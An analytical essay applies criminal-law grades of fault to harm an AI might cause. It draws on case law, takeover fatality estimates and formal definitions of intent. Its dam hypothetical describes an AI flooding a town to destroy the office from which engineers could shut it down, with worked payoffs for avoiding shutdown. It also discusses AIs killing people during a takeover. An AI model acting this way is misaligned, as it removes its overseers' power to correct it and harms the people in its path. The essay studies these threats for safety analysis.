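# Purpose, Knowledge, Recklessness and Negligence as Grades of Terminal, Instrumental and Incidental AI Harm

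## The four grades of fault and the three kinds of AI harm

Courts punish the same injury more or less severely depending on the state of mind of the person who caused it. A driver who swerves into a pedestrian on purpose commits a much more serious crime than one who kills a pedestrian while reading a text message. Most American lawyers use four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

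Writers on the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause sort harms into three classes instead. An AI might harm people because it wants the harm for its own sake (terminal harm), because the harm serves some further goal (instrumental harm), or as a by-product of something else it is doing (incidental harm). Both this scheme and the legal one pick out harm that somebody is trying to bring about, but they treat side effects differently. The AI typology puts all side effects in one class, while lawyers divide them according to what the person expected to happen or ought to have expected.

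### Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code

The four grades come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for state legislatures to borrow from. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, approved it in 1962. Robinson and Dubber's *The American Model Penal Code* (2007) lists thirty-four new state codes between 1962 and 1983 that show its influence. The Institute normally publishes "restatements", which summarise existing law, but its members thought American criminal law too chaotic to summarise, so they drafted a replacement.

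Much of the chaos came from the vocabulary for guilty states of mind. Over the centuries judges had accumulated dozens of terms, including general intent, specific intent, wilfulness and malice. H2O's *Model Penal Code*, a page in an open legal casebook, quotes the US Supreme Court, which in 2016 called them "overlapping and, frankly, confusing phrases". The code's drafters cut the list to four. They also dropped "intent" as a separate grade, and where the code uses "intentionally", it means "purposely". Robinson and Dubber explain that the drafters wanted definitions with fewer moral judgments and more things that a court could presumably test. They replaced "malice aforethought" with questions about what a person was trying to do and what he was aware of.

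Under section 2.02(2), a person acts purposely with respect to a result when causing it is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Recklessness and negligence each carry a further condition, so that ordinary carelessness is not criminal. For recklessness, disregarding the risk must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. For negligence, failing to notice the risk must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Neither "substantial" nor "practically certain" has a numerical threshold.

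In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court listed the four grades "in descending order of culpability". According to The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that reckless and negligent people show too little concern about a risk of injury, which is less bad than harming somebody deliberately.

Under Section 2.02(5), proof of a higher grade of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If recklessness is enough for a crime, then knowledge or purpose is enough too, and if knowledge is enough, so is purpose. The rule matters because purpose does not always include knowledge. Suppose a man fires a rifle at an enemy a mile away, hoping to hit him but expecting to miss. He is not aware that his shot is practically certain to kill, so he lacks knowledge as the drafters defined it. But he does have the purpose,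 so if the shot kills, a court can convict him under 2.02(5) of a crime that requires only knowing killing. Purpose therefore depends on what the person is trying to do, however likely he thinks he is to succeed.

### Grading each element separately

The drafters' other innovation was to stop looking for one state of mind per crime. They broke each offence into elements: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances, and the result. The prosecution must then prove a state of mind for each material element, meaning, roughly, each one that bears on the harm or on whether the person had a justification for causing it. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, puts this change among the reasons why many lawyers regard the mental-state provisions as the drafters' greatest achievement. (*Mens rea*, "guilty mind", is the traditional name for the mental part of a crime.)

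Suppose a state makes it a crime to destroy an occupied building with explosives. Setting off the explosives is the conduct, the destruction of the building is the result, and the presence of somebody inside is a circumstance. A demolition contractor blows up a derelict hotel. He means to set off the charges and bring the hotel down. He has heard that homeless people sometimes sleep there, and he goes ahead without checking. He acts purposely as to the conduct and the result, and recklessly as to the circumstance.

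Whether he is guilty depends on what the statute requires. If it names no mental state, recklessness is enough under 2.02(3), and he is guilty. If it reads "knowingly destroys an occupied building", "knowingly" applies under 2.02(4) to every element, including the presence of people inside, unless the legislature plainly meant otherwise. The contractor would then probably be acquitted. If the seriousness of the crime varies with the state of mind, 2.02(10) sets it by the lowest grade the prosecution has established for any material element. Here that is recklessness, even though he destroyed the hotel purposely.

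The tests for circumstances differ slightly from those for results. A person acts purposely as to a circumstance even if he only believes or hopes that it exists. Under 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is false. If the contractor had heard that people slept in the hotel nearly every night, he could hardly claim ignorance.

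Two smaller rules in the Model Penal Code are relevant to the kinds of plans people fear from AI. Under section 2.02(6), a conditional purpose still counts, so someone who plans to kill the guards only if they resist has a purpose to kill. Under section 2.02(9), a person need not know that his conduct is a crime, unless the offence or another provision requires that knowledge.

If a reasonable person would not have foreseen the harm, or if the risk was worth taking, the harm falls below negligence and is a blameless accident. Legislatures can still punish some of these cases, but section 2.05 allows liability without fault only for minor violations, which carry fines and other civil penalties, and for offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

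### Terminal, instrumental and incidental harm

The AI typology starts from an old distinction between terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. A harm can be either kind of goal. It can also be incidental, meaning that the agent neither wants the harm nor uses it, but causes it while pursuing other goals.

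No single paper seems to have coined the three labels as a set, though parts of the distinction appear in separate works. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI systems that aim at the wrong states of the world with systems that do "incidental or accidental damage", and thinks the former are much more dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which deals with risks of suffering on an enormous scale, has a category of "incidental s-risks" that includes the exploitation of future minds. In that example, the minds would be a means to somebody's end, and only their suffering would be incidental.

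*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts harms in the same way but more fully. Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He names three main causes of death, each matching a class in the typology.

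Deaths are instrumental if the AIs kill people to make the takeover more likely to succeed or to hold on to power afterwards. Greenblatt expects around 25% of people to die this way, with a 5% chance of extinction, assuming industrial expansion does not kill everyone. The share could be close to zero or a majority. Weaker AIs would be more dangerous in this respect, because they would find it harder to secure their position while leaving people alive.

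Incidental deaths would come from industrial expansion. AIs with that much power would probably build on a vast scale, and might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. Greenblatt gives this about a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone, and puts the deaths at around 30% of people in expectation. These estimates would be far higher if Greenblatt didn't guess that most such AIs would care at least slightly about human survival. Slight care could be enough because keeping people alive would take so few of their resources.

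Finally, the AIs might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, such as rewiring their minds without consent. Humans feature prominently in AI training data, so a system could come out of training with preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. He estimates an 8% chance that this motive causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

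Adding these up, with some rounding, gives about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of humanity. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. The figures are useful mainly for showing which causes one informed person takes most seriously, and the incidental cause contributes the most to the extinction estimate.

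Not everyone weighs the causes this way. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. He gives an incidental reason, that the AI would use up the sun and the biosphere for energy, and an instrumental one, that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment with a list of causes that put indifference last. He thinks people would more likely die in a war between AI systems, or because weak AIs found it hard to take over without killing, or because AIs had preferences that conflicted with human survival, perhaps including a dislike of humans.

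Greenblatt and Christiano differ partly because they classify the same causes differently. Greenblatt puts both a race between competing AIs and AIs' impatience under industrial expansion, among the things that could make sparing humans too burdensome. Christiano puts the race under conflict and the impatience under preferences. The typology is clearer than either list because it classifies the deaths themselves. If an AI strips the land in a hurry to beat a rival, the resulting deaths are incidental as long as they do nothing to help it win. Deaths are instrumental if the AI kills people because they are in its way. Some of the deaths Greenblatt puts under industrial expansion are therefore instrumental, since that heading includes killing humans who "mildly get in the way".

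### A dam and a town

An AI that operates a dam opens the gates one night and floods the town downstream. The flood and the damage are the same in all of the following versions.

- (a) The AI wants the flood. Training has left it with a goal that a flooded valley satisfies, and it has nothing else to gain.
- (b) The town contains a control office from which engineers can switch the AI off. The AI floods the town to destroy the office.
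- (c) Heavy rain threatens the turbines. The AI opens the gates to save them, sure that the town will flood.
- (d) The AI opens the gates to save the turbines and puts the chance of flooding the town at 5%.
- (e) The AI opens the gates to save the turbines and never checks what lies downstream.

Here, an AI "wants" the flood if supposing that it has this goal explains what it did and predicts what it will do next, such as looking for another way to release the water when somebody jams the gates. It "foresees" the flood if its choices fit a prediction that the flood will happen, as when it moves its own pumps out of the valley beforehand. Karnofsky uses "aims" in much the same way, as one might say that a chess program aims at checkmate. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess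 champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to make the point. It behaved as though it wanted to win but had no passion for chess. Whether an AI could have mental states in some richer sense is a separate dispute.

The typology sorts the five versions only by the role the flood plays for the AI. The flood is the goal in (a) and a tool in (b). In the three turbine versions it serves no purpose for the AI, so all three count as incidental, although in one the AI is certain it will drown a town and in another it has never thought of a town.

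The legal grades separate the versions of the turbine case by whether the AI is certain of the harm, knows of a risk, or should have known of one. In (a) and (b), belief doesn't affect the grade. If the AI in (b) doubts that the water will reach the control office and gives its plan a 5% chance, its grade is still purpose, as with the man with the rifle. The same 5% in the turbine case makes it reckless at most. So the harm's role determines whether the grade is purpose, and belief determines which of the lower grades applies, whereas the typology depends only on the harm's role.

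The nearest precedent for joining the two is Ashton's (2022) *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*. Ashton's procedure starts with the outcomes an AI's policy is meant to achieve, then adds every intermediate outcome necessary to achieve them, since both philosophers and lawyers treat a necessary means as intended. Ashton calls this the omelette requirement, because a cook cannot claim to have intended the omelette but not the broken eggs. Any other outcome the policy causes is a side effect, and the law can still find the agent knowing, reckless or negligent about it. Under this procedure, the flood in (b) is not a side effect.

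Ashton cites a definition common in AI safety research, used by Amodei and colleagues (2016), which defines a side effect as any negative effect that the agent's reward function does not explicitly represent. If the dam's reward function covers only electricity, then drowning the control office is a side effect by this definition, just as a puddle in the car park would be. Ashton objects that the label implicitly lowers responsibility for the harm, and (b) supports this objection.

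Other writers on AI sort harms first by what the AI believed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, and treats harms without such knowledge as mistakes. An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral, with no way to tell where the user is, has made a mistake. However, the paper uses "know" very broadly, to include harm from any cause that the system could in principle have predicted and that its designers would not endorse. An AI in (e) that had a map of the valley in its files and did not open it would probably count as knowing, though a court using section 2.02 would call it negligent.

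Yudkowsky and Soares mix the two questions, but the dam example makes them easy to separate. They expect a superintelligence to kill people "as a side effect or stepping stone", which covers the turbine versions and the control office. They reject the idea that an AI would carry on with its task without ever realising that humans would object, because a system good at predicting the world would know. They worry instead that it would not care. That rules out (e) for a sufficiently capable AI and leaves (b) and (c).

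A single act can also produce harms of different kinds, and grading by element is useful here. In (b), the AI needs the control office to be under water but doesn't need the families in the next street to drown. If it is sure that they will, it destroys the office purposely and kills the families knowingly. The first harm is instrumental and the second is incidental, so each harm has to be mapped separately. Here is a first pass for the flood alone.

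| Version | What the flood is to the AI | Kind of harm | What the AI expects | Grade of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It wants the flood | Its goal | Terminal | Any probability | Purpose |
| (b) It floods the town to destroy the control office | A means | Instrumental | Any probability | Purpose |
| (c) It saves the turbines, sure of the flood | A by-product | Incidental | Practical certainty | Knowledge |
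| (d) It saves the turbines, with a flood possible | A by-product | Incidental | A 5% chance | Recklessness if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable; blameless accident if it was worth taking |
| (e) It saves the turbines and never checks | A by-product | Incidental | Nothing either way | Negligence if a reasonable operator would have checked; otherwise blameless accident |

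## Purpose: harm as an end and harm as a means

An AI that floods a valley because it wants the valley flooded has a different goal from one that floods a town to destroy the engineers' control office, but both act purposely. The *Model Penal Code* defines purpose as having a "conscious object" to cause a result, and it sets no condition on why the person wants to cause it. A man who poisons his aunt for her money might have been happy to get it without killing her, but he still kills her purposely, because he is trying to cause her death when he pours the poison.

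### The bribe that was meant to expose a mayor

In 1959 John Smith, of Castleford in Yorkshire, offered the local mayor £500 to use his influence to get the council to sell Smith some land. The Independent's *Our Learned Friend* treats the offer as plain corruption. Smith's defence was that he suspected the mayor of corruption and wanted to expose him, but the appeal judges upheld his conviction in 1960. Smith could expose the mayor only if the mayor accepted, so he intended the corrupt bargain as a means, whatever good he hoped would come of it.

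The case also depended on the meaning of "corruptly". Smith broke an Act of 1889 that punished anyone who "corruptly" offered a reward to a public servant, and Parliament had not defined the word. *Reforming Bribery*, a consultation paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes how judges disagreed about it. In cases from 1957 and 1967, judges suggested that the prosecution had to prove dishonesty, a reading under which Smith's motive might have led to his acquittal. The judges in his own case required only an intent to corrupt, and according to *Reforming Bribery*, most later appeal courts agreed with them. The Court of Appeal of the Bahamas, in *Inferenta v R* (1972), cited Smith's case for a similar reading, that a person acts corruptly if he intends to enter into a corrupt bargain.

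English judges have stated the rule about means more directly in murder cases. In 1974 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the appeal of Pearl Hyam, who had set fire to a rival's house and killed two children. Lord Hailsham, one of the judges, thought that intention must include "the means as well as the end". In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), the philosopher R. A. Duff explains that Hyam's end was to frighten the other woman into leaving town, and her means was to endanger the people in the house. She therefore intended the danger, but the deaths did not help her achieve her end.

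The means in the dam example need the same careful description. In (b), the AI must put the control office out of action. If the engineers can switch the AI off only from that building, killing them gains it nothing once the building is flooded. If they carry remote controls, the AI needs the engineers gone too, and their deaths become part of its plan.

A person can intend a result without liking it. A patient who has a tooth pulled doesn't want the extraction for its own sake, but he goes to the dentist in order to have it. The 1985 draft of a criminal code for England defined acting purposely as wanting the result. The 1989 draft replaced "wanting" with acting "in order to" bring the result about, which is also how Duff explains the central meaning of intention. The second wording suits an AI better because it does not depend on whether the system has anything like human desire.

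Acting out of fear for one's life does not change the grade. Lynch drove members of the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, to and from the place where they killed a policeman, and said that they would have shot him if he had refused. Lord Morris, one of the judges who heard his appeal, thought that a person in this position acts "most unwillingly but yet intentionally". Whether the threat gave Lynch a defence was a separate question. Duff doubts that the driving settles what Lynch intended, because Lynch might have argued that he intended only to drive and merely foresaw that this would help the killers. The AI in (b) is also trying to avoid being switched off, but it could not make that argument about the flood, because it needs the water to reach the office.

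### Two definitions for algorithms

Ashton has turned these legal rules into definitions that somebody could apply to an algorithm. An agent *directly intends* a result by an action if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe the result or infer that it has happened.
3. By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result.

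The fourth condition is the hard one, because "aims" is nearly as vague as "intends". Ashton gets round this by asking what the agent would have done if the action could not have produced the result. If it would have done something else, it was aiming at the result. Suppose engineers build a barrier just below the dam, so that opening the gates cannot flood anything. The AI in (a) now has no reason to open them. The AI in (c) opens them anyway, because it was only trying to save the turbines.

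*Means-end intent* is a more exact version of the omelette requirement. An agent intends an intermediate result if it directly intends some further result, its course of action includes the action that causes the intermediate result, and it cannot reach the further result without the intermediate one. In (b), the action is opening the gates, the intermediate result is a flooded control office, and the further result is that the AI stays switched on. Ashton then states as a theorem that a means-end intended result is as culpable as a directly intended one, but supports it only with the authority of criminal lawyers and Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning, rather than a derivation.

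"Necessary" has to mean necessary to the plan that the agent is actually following. Read literally, the requirement would clear the AI in (b) of intending the flood if it could also have stayed on by cutting the office's data cable. But a murderer who shoots his victim intends the shooting even if he could have used a knife. The question about what the agent would otherwise have done needs no such qualification. If the gates could not have drowned the office, the AI would have cut the cable instead, so it was aiming at the drowning. The same question therefore identifies the flood as intended in both (a) and (b).

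Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal counterpart using causal models, which are diagrams with equations showing what an agent's decision affects and what the agent values. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed. For example, a robot that fetches coffee gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If somebody guaranteed any one of these steps, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them. Ward and colleagues also prove that the pattern of arrows that allows an agent to intend an outcome is the same one that gives it an instrumental incentive to control that outcome, as earlier researchers defined such incentives. In these models, then, intending a means is equivalent to having an instrumental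 goal. The definition excludes side effects, even when the agent is sure of them. The team also tests a behavioural version of the definition on trained systems.

The two approaches give different answers when an agent has more than one reason. Suppose heavy rain threatens the turbines, the AI also wants to destroy the control office, and either reason would be enough to make it open the gates. The AI would open the gates even if the water could not reach the office, so by Ashton's test it does not aim to destroy the office. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. Keeping the gates shut is as good as opening them only if the turbines are safe and the office is destroyed, so by their test the AI intends both. Their answer is better, because a man who burns down his house to collect the insurance and kill his lodger intends to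 kill the lodger, even if he would have burned it down for the insurance alone.

### Long shots and plans with an "if"

A man who shoots at an enemy a mile away, hoping to kill him but expecting to miss, acts purposely because the definition of purpose does not require the harm to be likely. If low odds were an excuse, people could attempt unlikely murders without risk of punishment.

Purpose still requires some prospect of success, at least in the agent's own belief. Duff discusses a civil case, *Cunliffe v Goodman*, about whether a landlord intended to demolish a building when she had not yet obtained the licences for it. Lord Asquith thought that a person can intend only what she has a reasonable prospect of bringing about herself, so she can hope for sunshine tomorrow but cannot intend it. His test suits a project that depends on other people's decisions, but it would mean that the distant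 rifleman does not intend to hit his target. Ashton's third condition is weaker, requiring only that the agent believe its action could work.

An agent can act with the purpose of causing harm even if it is wrong to believe the harm is possible. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of attempting an impossible crime if it would have been a crime had the facts been as he believed. By the same reasoning, an AI that opens a reservoir's gates to drown the control office, believing the reservoir is full, has the same purpose even if the reservoir is empty. Purpose is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is on any one occasion, but a better guide over time, because an agent that is trying to cause a harm can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

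Purpose can also be conditional. The carjacker in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to give up their keys, and argued that he therefore lacked the intent to kill that the statute required. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Under section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose likewise counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Somebody who picks up a coat, intending to keep it only if it is his own, has no purpose to steal. An AI that would kill people only if they resisted falls outside this exception, because meeting the condition leads to the killing.

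This rule covers a great deal of AI behaviour, because a trained system's policy is in effect a long list of conditional instructions for responding to different inputs. Ashton defines an agent as having *ulterior intent* if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the harm and is already committed to acting that way should the situation arise, however unlikely that is. Ashton concludes that an AI with a criminal policy for some foreseeable situation would be committing a crime under the 1981 Act from the moment somebody deployed it.

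A disposition to do harm in some situation is not yet a purpose. Nearly everybody would do something terrible in some situation without intending it now, and an attempt under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". An AI that keeps a reservoir high so that it can flood the control office if an engineer tries to switch it off has a conditional purpose. An AI that would think of the flood only after somebody threatened it has no such purpose yet, though it may be just as dangerous. The two are hard to tell apart when the AI follows a fixed policy, because in a sense it is already committed to everything it would do. Ashton's requirement that the agent foresee the situation helps, but an agent could foresee being threatened without having planned its response.

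### When the reason for the harm goes away

An AI that would kill only if resisted has a reason to leave cooperative people alone. More generally, instrumental harm can be expected to stop when it no longer helps the agent or when the agent finds an easier way to get the same thing, while terminal harm can be expected to continue. The AIs in the dam cases would respond to changes in their circumstances as follows, assuming that each one understands the change and replans.

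| What changes | (a) Wants the flood | (b) Floods the town to destroy the office | (c), (d) and (e) Save the turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers give up their power to switch the AI off | Floods the valley | Leaves the gates shut | Open the gates |
| The AI finds that it can cheaply cut the office's data cable | Floods the valley | Cuts the cable and leaves the gates shut | Open the gates |
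| A barrier below the dam holds back the water | Looks for another way to flood the valley | Looks for another way to disable the office | Open the gates, and the town stays dry |
| Another river floods the valley first | Leaves the gates shut, if one flood is enough | Leaves the gates shut | Open the gates |
| A new spillway protects the turbines | Floods the valley | Floods the valley | Leave the gates shut |

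Only the changes to the off switch and the data cable distinguish the AI that wants the flood for its own sake from the AI that uses it as a means. Both look for a way around the barrier. Both also intend the flood in Ward and colleagues' sense, and telling them apart requires guaranteeing what the flood was supposed to achieve. If the AI is certain to stay switched on and still opens the gates, it had some other reason for the flood.

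Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the AI in (b) values staying switched on at 100, thinks there is a 30% chance that the engineers will switch it off, and loses 10 units' worth of water by opening the gates. Doing nothing gives it an expected value of 70. Flooding the office removes the danger and leaves it with 90, so it opens the gates. If the chance of being switched off were below 10%, the flood would lose more than it saved. If the AI could instead cut the cable at a loss of 2, it would get 98 and have no reason to flood the office, however likely the engineers were to switch it off.

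Now suppose the AI in (a) gains 50 from the flood and loses the same 10 units of water. It opens the gates for a net gain of 40, however safe it was beforehand. But terminal harm responds to incentives too. Suppose this AI also values staying on at 100, and the engineers, who would otherwise leave it alone, have a 60% chance of switching it off after a flood. Opening the gates is now worth 50 − 10 − 60 = −20, so it leaves them shut. If the engineers then give up the off switch, the gain is 40 again and the AI floods the valley. Giving up the switch makes the AI in (b) harmless, so anyone who wants to reassure a dangerous AI needs to know which kind it is.

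The contrast largely disappears in two situations. The first is when the AI faces a lasting threat, such as the one Soares describes, that surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence. They could keep trying as long as they had the people and the computers. Until the AI found an easier way to protect itself, its instrumental reason to kill them would last as long as a terminal one.

The second is an agent that doesn't replan. Ward and colleagues show that their test of behaviour matches what the agent itself intends only if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it still chooses well when circumstances change. Many systems that learn by trial and error have no model of what their actions cause and simply repeat what worked in training. Such a system might have learned to open the gates whenever staff gathered in the control office, and might keep doing so after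 the office had lost its switch, behaving exactly like an AI that wants floods. So harm that continues after it stops being useful is only moderate evidence of a terminal goal.

### Whether to split the grade

Research on human goals suggests why lawyers and forecasters want the word "purpose" to mean different things. *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) compares the legal grades with psychologists' models, in which goals form a hierarchy with a few abstract goals at the top, many concrete subgoals below them, and the means below those. The intent a court looks for is usually a subgoal of the motive, though sometimes the two are the same. In (a) the flood is at the top of the hierarchy, while in (b) it sits beneath staying switched on, which itself probably serves whatever the AI is for. Psychologists reserve "purpose" for the top layer, so the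 word covers much less in their work than in a courtroom.

Harm's position in the hierarchy determines which changes will stop it and which will only redirect it, so it is important for prediction and suggests where to intervene. People can deal with (b) from outside, by removing the threat to the AI or giving it an easier way to be safe. The AI in (a) needs different goals or containment. Greenblatt's separate estimates for the two causes of death depend on the same distinction.

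Motive helps a jury decide what happened, but it doesn't change the grade of the crime. Creim and Burrow point out that prosecutors don't have to prove motive for most crimes, but they like to. A motive makes it more likely that the defendant did it, and the lack of one can be strong evidence that he didn't.

Splitting purpose into two grades of blame would have odd results. A hired killer kills for money, so his victim's death is instrumental. If terminal harm were graded above instrumental harm, he would rank below a sadist who kills for pleasure, and so would nearly everyone who kills for an inheritance or to silence a witness. The hired killer is just as determined that his victim should die and will adjust his aim just as carefully, though many people do think the sadist is worse. Defendants would also have a reason to claim a further goal, as Smith did with his story about exposing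 the mayor.

Jurors would probably also struggle with an extra line between harm as an end and harm as a means. Creim and Burrow review three studies in which people matched descriptions of behaviour to the existing grades. They did reasonably well but tended to confuse neighbouring grades. In another study, when punishment depended on the grade, people were willing to choose a higher one than the facts supported if they thought the person was morally bad in other ways. None of this work tested the line between end and means, but that line would separate two closely neighbouring grades, and a sadist is the sort of defendant jurors would want to put on the worse side of it.

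Psychology also complicates the forecasters' split, because some agents will fall between (a) and (b). Creim and Burrow treat the legal grades as separate categories but goals as a continuum. An AI might flood a valley partly because it mildly prefers the valley flooded and partly because the flood makes it a little more secure, and removing either reason would stop it from doing so.

Recording an AI's further aim does not require a fifth grade. In burglary, the prosecution must prove that the defendant meant to break in and, separately, that he meant to commit a crime such as theft once inside. An investigator studying a flood caused by an AI could likewise grade it as purpose and note beside the grade what, if anything, the AI was trying to gain by it.

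## Knowledge: side effects the agent is sure of

The owner of an aircraft hides a bomb on board, timed to explode in flight, so that he can claim the insurance on the plane. He has nothing against the passengers and would be glad if they all survived, but he knows they won't. He destroys the plane purposely, because that is how he gets the money. The passengers' deaths are neither his end nor his means, so he causes them knowingly rather than purposely.

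*Report No. 2* (2017) of the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, which drafted a new criminal code for Washington, separates purpose from knowledge with a test borrowed from Duff, which is whether the defendant would think he had failed if the result did not happen. The owner would think his plan had gone perfectly if every passenger somehow parachuted to safety and the insurer still paid, but he would think he had failed if the plane landed intact.

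Under the *Model Penal Code*, the owner kills the passengers knowingly because he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to kill them. "Practically" allows for unlikely events. A mechanic might find the bomb, or fog might ground the plane, but the owner still acts knowingly as long as he regards such events as remote. The AI that opens the dam's gates to save its turbines, sure that the town will flood, also acts knowingly.

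### A separate grade or a kind of intention

American lawyers traditionally used "intent" both for wanting a result and for being practically certain of it. The code's drafters separated the two as purpose and knowledge. In an example from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, a children's rights campaigner knowingly kills a night guard when she blows up a factory that uses child labour, sure that he will die but wishing that he wouldn't.

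The distinction between purpose and knowledge seldom decides guilt, as the drafters admitted in their commentary, because knowledge is enough for most crimes. Prosecutors must prove purpose for a few, including treason, where they must show that the defendant meant to aid the enemy.

The word "knowledge" doesn't fit when the plan fails, because nobody can know something false. An owner whose bomb is a dud was convinced that the passengers would die, but he did not know it. The Commission therefore redefined "intent" for unfinished crimes as the belief that a result is practically certain. The same change is needed for an AI that opens the gates in a simulation it believes is real.

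English law has no separate grade of knowledge for killing. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, so judges had to decide whether being sure of a death amounts to intending it. When the House of Lords upheld Pearl Hyam's conviction by three votes to two, the majority judges each used a different test. One thought it enough that she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk. In 1985 the Lords raised the standard to a probability "little short of overwhelming".

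The present test comes from a case much like Hyam's. Ransford Nedrick, who had a grudge against a woman, poured paraffin through her letter box and lit it. The fire killed her twelve-year-old son. Nedrick told the police he had only wanted to frighten her. In *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal reduced his murder conviction to manslaughter because the trial judge had told jurors that foreseeing a high probability of serious injury was enough for murder. Lord Lane's direction for future trials was that jurors may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this.

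In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords approved Lord Lane's direction, with Lord Steyn replacing "infer" with "find". A father had lost his temper, thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface and killed him. The trial judge first used Lord Lane's words, but the next day he told jurors that they could convict the father of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. Lord Steyn held that this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and the Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

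English lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing a result as virtually certain is a form of intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Lord Lane had treated such foresight as evidence, and his direction tells jurors when they may not find intention but never when they must. On his view, jurors could be sure that the aircraft owner foresaw the deaths as virtually certain and still decline to find that he intended them. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that foresight would be enough to establish knowledge, and jurors would not have to decide whether he also intended the deaths.

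The disagreement could matter more if Parliament adopts a proposal in the Law Commission's 2026 consultation, *Law of homicide*, to divide murder into two degrees, with intentional killing in the first. The meaning of "intention" would then help decide the degree of murder as well as whether a killing was murder at all.

Virtual certainty is a demanding test, and Lord Steyn accepted that it may rule out a murder conviction for a terrorist whose bomb kills the expert who comes to defuse it. The terrorist may not have been virtually certain that the expert would die, so he may be guilty only of manslaughter, although a judge can still sentence him to life.

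### Sure of the deaths without intending them

The answer about the passengers is different under formal tests based on what an agent would otherwise have done. Ward and colleagues use the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway.

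In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton puts numbers on the aircraft bomb example. The owner values the insurance payment at 100 and a day's shopping, his alternative, at 1. Suppose he values the deaths at −50, because he would feel bad about them. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 50 = 50 to him, more than shopping, so he plants it.

Applying Ward and colleagues' test to these figures gives the following results:

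- If he is certain to get the money whatever he does, shopping is worth 101 and the bomb is still worth 50. He goes shopping, so he intended to get the money.
- If the passengers are certain to die whatever he does, shopping is worth 1 − 50 = −49 and the bomb is still worth 50. He plants it, so he did not intend the deaths.

Ashton finds the same result under two earlier definitions, one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and one from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. The second depends, roughly, on whether the agent would change its plan if the outcome could not happen. It would not, because a bomb that could not kill anyone would be worth 100 to the owner.

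These answers are correct as far as they go, because the owner isn't trying to kill anyone. But such a definition is dangerous as a safety rule, because an AI trained never to intend a death, in this sense, could still use the bomb. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton expects algorithms to commit crimes more often as side effects than as aims, because a system that pursues one outcome with little common sense will adopt plans that no decent person would consider.

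Ashton's remedy is to define oblique intention separately. An agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that the result will follow, either from its action or from its success. The test refers only to the agent's probabilities, not to what it values. The agent must have some goal, but an investigator could apply the part of the test that concerns the action without identifying that goal.

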